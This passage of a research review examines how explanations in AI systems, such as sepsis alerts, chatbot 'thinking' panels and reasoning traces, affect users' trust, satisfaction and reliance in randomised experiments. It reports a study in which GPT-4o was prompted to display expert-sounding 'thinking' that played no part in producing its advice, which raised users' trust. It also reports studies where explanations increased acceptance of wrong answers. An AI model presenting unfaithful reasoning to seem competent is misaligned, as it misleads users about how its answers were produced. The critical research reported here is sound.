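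Explanations in sepsis alerts can also help a patient's family and future patients, whom a satisfaction survey of clinicians would leave out. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient dies, investigators can review the explanation, provided the hospital kept a copy of the display. They can then see whether the starred measurement was a clear warning, a faulty test result or a fast heart rate that the doctor reasonably put down to pain.

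Explaining how a sepsis model works can also help people who never treat patients, such as those who inspect the model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes how the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk cases, but only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was largely detecting that doctors were already suspicious. An inspector who knew which inputs the model relied on might have suspected this, but would still have needed the test on earlier data to find out how much it mattered.

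The objection that good test results make explanations unnecessary is largely right when a hospital is deciding whether to use a system, since doctors also prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. But an average success rate doesn't show what went wrong with a particular patient. A more serious objection is that explanations could shift blame onto clinicians. If the page displayed a starred lactate value, a hospital or vendor might argue that the doctor should have acted on it, even if the doctor had ten seconds to read the page. A record of the explanation should therefore also show what else the doctor had to deal with at the time, such as the number of other alerts.

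Recordings raise a similar problem. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a 2026 policy paper, argues that transcripts would let auditors check a clinician's reasoning against medical guidelines, though clinicians don't say all of their reasoning aloud. It also notes that companies have no common standard for handling audio and transcripts. If a hospital deletes the recording soon after the clinician signs, the link can help with checks that day but not with a complaint a year later. Keeping the recording longer would preserve the evidence, but also a lot of private conversation that patients may not want stored.

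## Controlled experiments: whether explanations change ratings

A randomised experiment is the best way to find out whether an explanation feature changes people's ratings, since reviews and complaints show only what people think of the feature. Most of these experiments find that explanations make people trust an AI system somewhat more. Fewer have measured satisfaction, and their results are less clear. An explanation can also raise trust without being true. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) found that people gave a chatbot higher scores for understanding and trust after reading expert-sounding "thinking" that played no part in producing its advice. In other experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

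### What random assignment adds

People readily predict that explanations will increase their trust. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people about a proposed tool that would summarise patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals. About 82% said that explanations would increase their trust in it. They may have been right, but they hadn't used the tool.

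A randomised experiment doesn't rely on such predictions. It also avoids the problem with the G2 reviews, where people who love a product tend to praise everything about it. However, researchers often change more than they intend. For example, adding an explanation can also make a page longer, slower or more impressive.

### A chatbot that displayed its "thinking"

Cox and colleagues asked 234 people in the US to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered each message with one short suggestion. About a third of the participants saw only the suggestion. The others first saw a panel of "thinking" text for five seconds. The text stressed emotional support for one group and expertise for the other.

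One participant in the expert group felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. According to the panel, the participant would receive "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then suggested setting aside regular time for calls or visits.

| Measure | No thinking | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
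| Emotional responsiveness, 0–100 | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 | Supportive above both others |
| Understanding and trust, 0–100 | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 | Expert above no thinking |
| Overall empathy, 0–100 | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 | Supportive above no thinking |
| Warmth, 1–7 | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 | Supportive above no thinking |
| Competence, 1–7 | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 | Not significant |
| Respect, 1–7 | 5.26 | 5.51 | 5.49 | Not significant |
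| Wish to talk to it again, 1–7 | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 | Not significant |

Expert-sounding text raised the score for understanding and trust by 9.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18. Only one of the four questions behind that score is about trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions.

The effect of supportive text on emotional responsiveness is better established than its effect on trust. The p-value for differences between the groups was 0.003 for emotional responsiveness but 0.04 for understanding and trust. The study had seven measures, so one result at the 0.04 level could easily be due to chance.

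The study's closest measure of satisfaction was whether people wanted to talk to the chatbot again. Both groups that saw thinking gave higher ratings on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true gain from supportive text could be anything from nothing to about one point on the seven-point scale, so the study was too small to show whether the text makes people want to talk to the chatbot again.

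### Text written for show

The final suggestions came from the same prompt in all three groups. GPT-4o wrote the displayed text from a separate prompt, with instructions to write a sentence or two about the chatbot's "values and intentions" and not about the exact reply. So the displayed text neither produced the suggestion nor explained it. A commercial reasoning model writes its reasoning before the answer, and the reasoning can affect the answer even when it isn't faithful.

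GPT-4o mentioned reliable knowledge in its "thoughts" because it had been prompted to, but participants had no way of knowing this. One wrote that the "thoughts" had "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources".

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a company can improve some ratings with text that merely sounds caring or competent, but weak evidence about real explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a similar result from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. When each person saw only one kind of explanation, people found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

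The text may not account for the whole effect in Cox's experiment. The researchers describe the five-second panel only for the groups that saw thinking and don't mention a matching wait for the control group, which probably got its answers sooner. Some participants took the wait as a sign of effort, including one who said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence".

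The wait can't explain everything, because both thinking groups waited equally long and the supportive text scored about ten points higher on emotional responsiveness. But ratings of understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the two texts, so the wait could explain more of the gain on those measures. A control group that watched a "thinking" animation without any text would have separated the effect of the wait from the effect of the text.

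### Delay, fakery and raised expectations

The wait also annoyed people; one participant was "irritated because it took too long". Another wanted "simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion". Some found the supportive text patronising or fake. Others found the expert text cold, especially when they had described a painful situation.

Participants in both groups complained that the text had led them to expect more than a short, general suggestion. One said that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Each participant had only two brief exchanges with the chatbot, so the ratings may understate this problem. A daily user would probably learn that the promise of expert guidance made little difference to the advice.

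But some people who saw no thinking also complained, calling the chatbot boring or saying it had put in minimal effort, although its suggestions came from the same prompt. Adding such text may therefore make a chatbot seem somewhat warmer but disappoint or irritate some users. How many people felt each way is unknown, because the researchers asked open-ended questions and didn't count the answers.

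### Experiments that measured satisfaction

Yanyun Wang and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot answers that had no explanation, step-by-step reasoning, or references at the end. According to Cox and colleagues, the answers with references produced the highest satisfaction. This fits the findings from AI search, where users preferred answers with more links and adding links raised trust slightly.

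The summary doesn't give the size of the difference. It also appears beside one that makes a loan experiment's results sound better than they were, so the ranking is best treated as suggestive. Even if the ranking is right, participants may have liked having references without opening any of them.

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more satisfied when they can change a model's reasoning. Their prototype, Hippo, breaks the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model into a tree of short notes. Users can edit, add or delete notes, and Hippo sometimes stops to ask them a question. It then writes an answer based on the edited reasoning.

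Sixteen people used both Hippo and a simpler version, which displayed the reasoning as ordinary editable text. They asked for advice on dilemmas such as whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food. Ratings were out of seven:

| Question | Plain editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
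| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Would use it for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

People clearly felt more in control, but the gain in satisfaction could be due to chance. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. One participant thought the simpler version's answer was "already very decent", which left little room to improve.

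The comparison also doesn't show whether visible reasoning is better than none, because both versions displayed it. Hippo's answers could include personal details people gave in reply to its questions, so any gain in satisfaction might come from better advice. One participant described a friend who tended to "gaslight" and was excited when the answer explained how to respond to that.

Eleven of the 16 participants said they rarely or never read the reasoning in the chatbots they normally used. Some also wouldn't want to take part in the reasoning. A film producer found the process "too logical" and thought a model that needed to check in so often was probably "not that good".

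### Format and detail

The format of an explanation may matter less than having one at all. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Its explanations were pictures, rules or ordinary sentences. Trust was higher with an explanation than without one, and it didn't differ significantly between the three formats. However, scores for familiarity and for people's general tendency to trust automation also rose. A single explanation shouldn't change that general tendency much, so something other than the explanations may have caused some of the gain in trust.

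Many explanations are charts, which users may need help reading. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested text that a language model had written to accompany seven kinds of chart, such as a map of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the chart by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The gains were larger for people who had seen fewer such charts before. Because people rated their own understanding, the results don't show whether they read the charts correctly.

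AI-ALOE, a US research institute for AI in adult education, summarises a study by Lingqing Wang and colleagues of how 87 people responded to explanations in everyday situations. How easy an explanation was to understand mattered most. Contrastive explanations, which explain why the system chose one option over another, often had negative effects, although researchers commonly recommend them.

More detail can also reduce trust. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the best-known example. Students in an online course marked one another's work, and software adjusted the marks to correct for biased markers. Some students saw only their final grade, others also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw the explanation and the original marks.

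Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the original marks to the explanation reduced their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made little difference.

Suppose a student's classmates gave marks of 88, 84 and 80, and the software turned these into a 77. An explanation that some markers are too generous might make the 77 seem fair. But if the student also sees the original marks, all higher than 77, they have a specific reason to object and to trust the software less. If the adjustment was wrong, that loss of trust is useful. A company that measured only trust would stop showing the original marks, even though the student needs them to appeal.

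### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with explainability:

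0.196² = 0.038, or just under 4%

The other 96% is associated with other factors, such as the system's accuracy, how trusting people are in general, and errors in measuring trust.

Four percent sounds negligible, but it can be a noticeable difference between groups. If the correlation came from an experiment with two equal groups, the gap between them would be:

2 × 0.196 ÷ √(1 − 0.196²) = 0.40 standard deviations

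If you picked one person from each group at random, the person with the explanation would report more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. In Cox's experiment, expert-sounding text that explained nothing raised trust by 0.37 standard deviations, about as much as the average explanation in this literature, though the two measures of trust differ.

The correlation between explainability and trust varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report that 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. From their figures, the true correlation in most settings would be between about 0.01, which is almost no link, and 0.38, which is nearly twice the average. A product team therefore can't assume that its own feature would have the average effect.

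The pooled figure itself also warrants caution, because Atf and Lewis don't give a separate estimate for randomised experiments. In a survey, as in the G2 reviews, a general liking for the system could raise both scores and make the correlation larger than the effect of adding an explanation.

The paper is also inconsistent in places. It calls the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results, where 0.1 to 0.3 counts as weak. It reports that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally produce a correlation. The studies mainly covered older kinds of AI, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

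### Loan decisions when the AI is wrong

An increase in trust helps users only if they can still reject bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, a 2025 study of explainable AI (XAI) by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answers.

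One group got the advice with no explanation. A second could use a dashboard to explore explanations, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most. Three other groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chatbot. One chatbot followed a script, another also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own, and the third used GPT-4 to answer questions freely.

| Version | Final decisions that matched the AI's | Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | Correct final decisions | Average time |
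|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that compared reasons | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation increased over-reliance. When the AI contradicted people who were right at first, those without explanations usually kept their answer, while those with the GPT-4 chatbot nearly always gave it up. Among the groups with explanations, the chatbot group was also the worst at identifying which facts had influenced the AI.

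Explanations also made people more willing to accept the AI's advice when they themselves had been wrong, though this gain was significant only for the scripted chatbot. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the groups didn't differ significantly in correct decisions. A participant who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 70%, better than the average in any group.

The effect on stated trust was smaller than the effect on behaviour. People with the dashboard or either scripted chatbot found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but they didn't rate its reliability or their overall trust in it significantly higher. He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation produced higher trust than the dashboard, though that difference wasn't significant either.

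Other kinds of information may help people resist bad advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with an explanation that contradicted itself.

The finding about sources is more encouraging than the research on AI search, where irrelevant links seemed to get about as many votes as supporting ones. People in an experiment who have to judge whether an answer is right have more reason to use a source than someone with a passing question. The result may therefore show how sources can help when people pay attention to them, which most users of AI search rarely seem to do.

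### Experiments with real reasoning text

Palod and colleagues tested the actual reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but would struggle with the problems, which came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of R1's answers as right or wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

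The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Explanation rated helpful |
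|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the raw reasoning accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right.

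The paper recommends giving arguments for and against, since the group that saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so by a rough calculation a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, and all the changes in the acceptance of wrong answers were smaller than that.

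The ratings differ much more for helpfulness, meaning whether the explanation helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People rated the argument for the answer highest, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced. They rated the raw reasoning from the model that gave the answer lowest.

People also judged answers less accurately when they found the raw reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't find the reasoning helpful. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

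A larger experiment had less favourable results for raw reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw the full reasoning before the answer, and others saw a summary beside the answer.

Summaries made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more, but didn't help them solve more problems. With a verbose open-weight model, people who saw the full reasoning did worse than people who saw only the answer. All groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues link this overconfidence to enjoyment rather than trust, perhaps because text that is pleasant to read makes a problem seem easier.

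This is some of the best evidence that a reasoning summary can improve users' experience without improving their results, and it gives some support to Google's decision to show summaries in the Gemini app. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) is consistent with this, since people rated R1's raw reasoning the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the kinds tested.

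But neither study tested whether the text helps users spot misread instructions, which is what the developers in the Gemini forum wanted it for. The developers knew what they had meant, so they could recognise a misreading much more easily than someone new to a logic problem can recognise a faulty step.

People do notice some faulty steps. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had 68 people check factual answers that came with either sound or flawed reasoning. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning began by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Accepting the Miami answer wasn't a mistake, because the answer was right, and some participants may have known that.

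Sun and colleagues also varied one sentence at the end of the reasoning. People accepted 96% of the AI's answers when that sentence expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed uncertainty. This gap was at least as large as the one between sound and flawed reasoning, even though the confident sentence contained no evidence about the question. Showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference, but with fewer than 25 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

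Many people don't notice errors in a model's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who missed an error often reported high trust.
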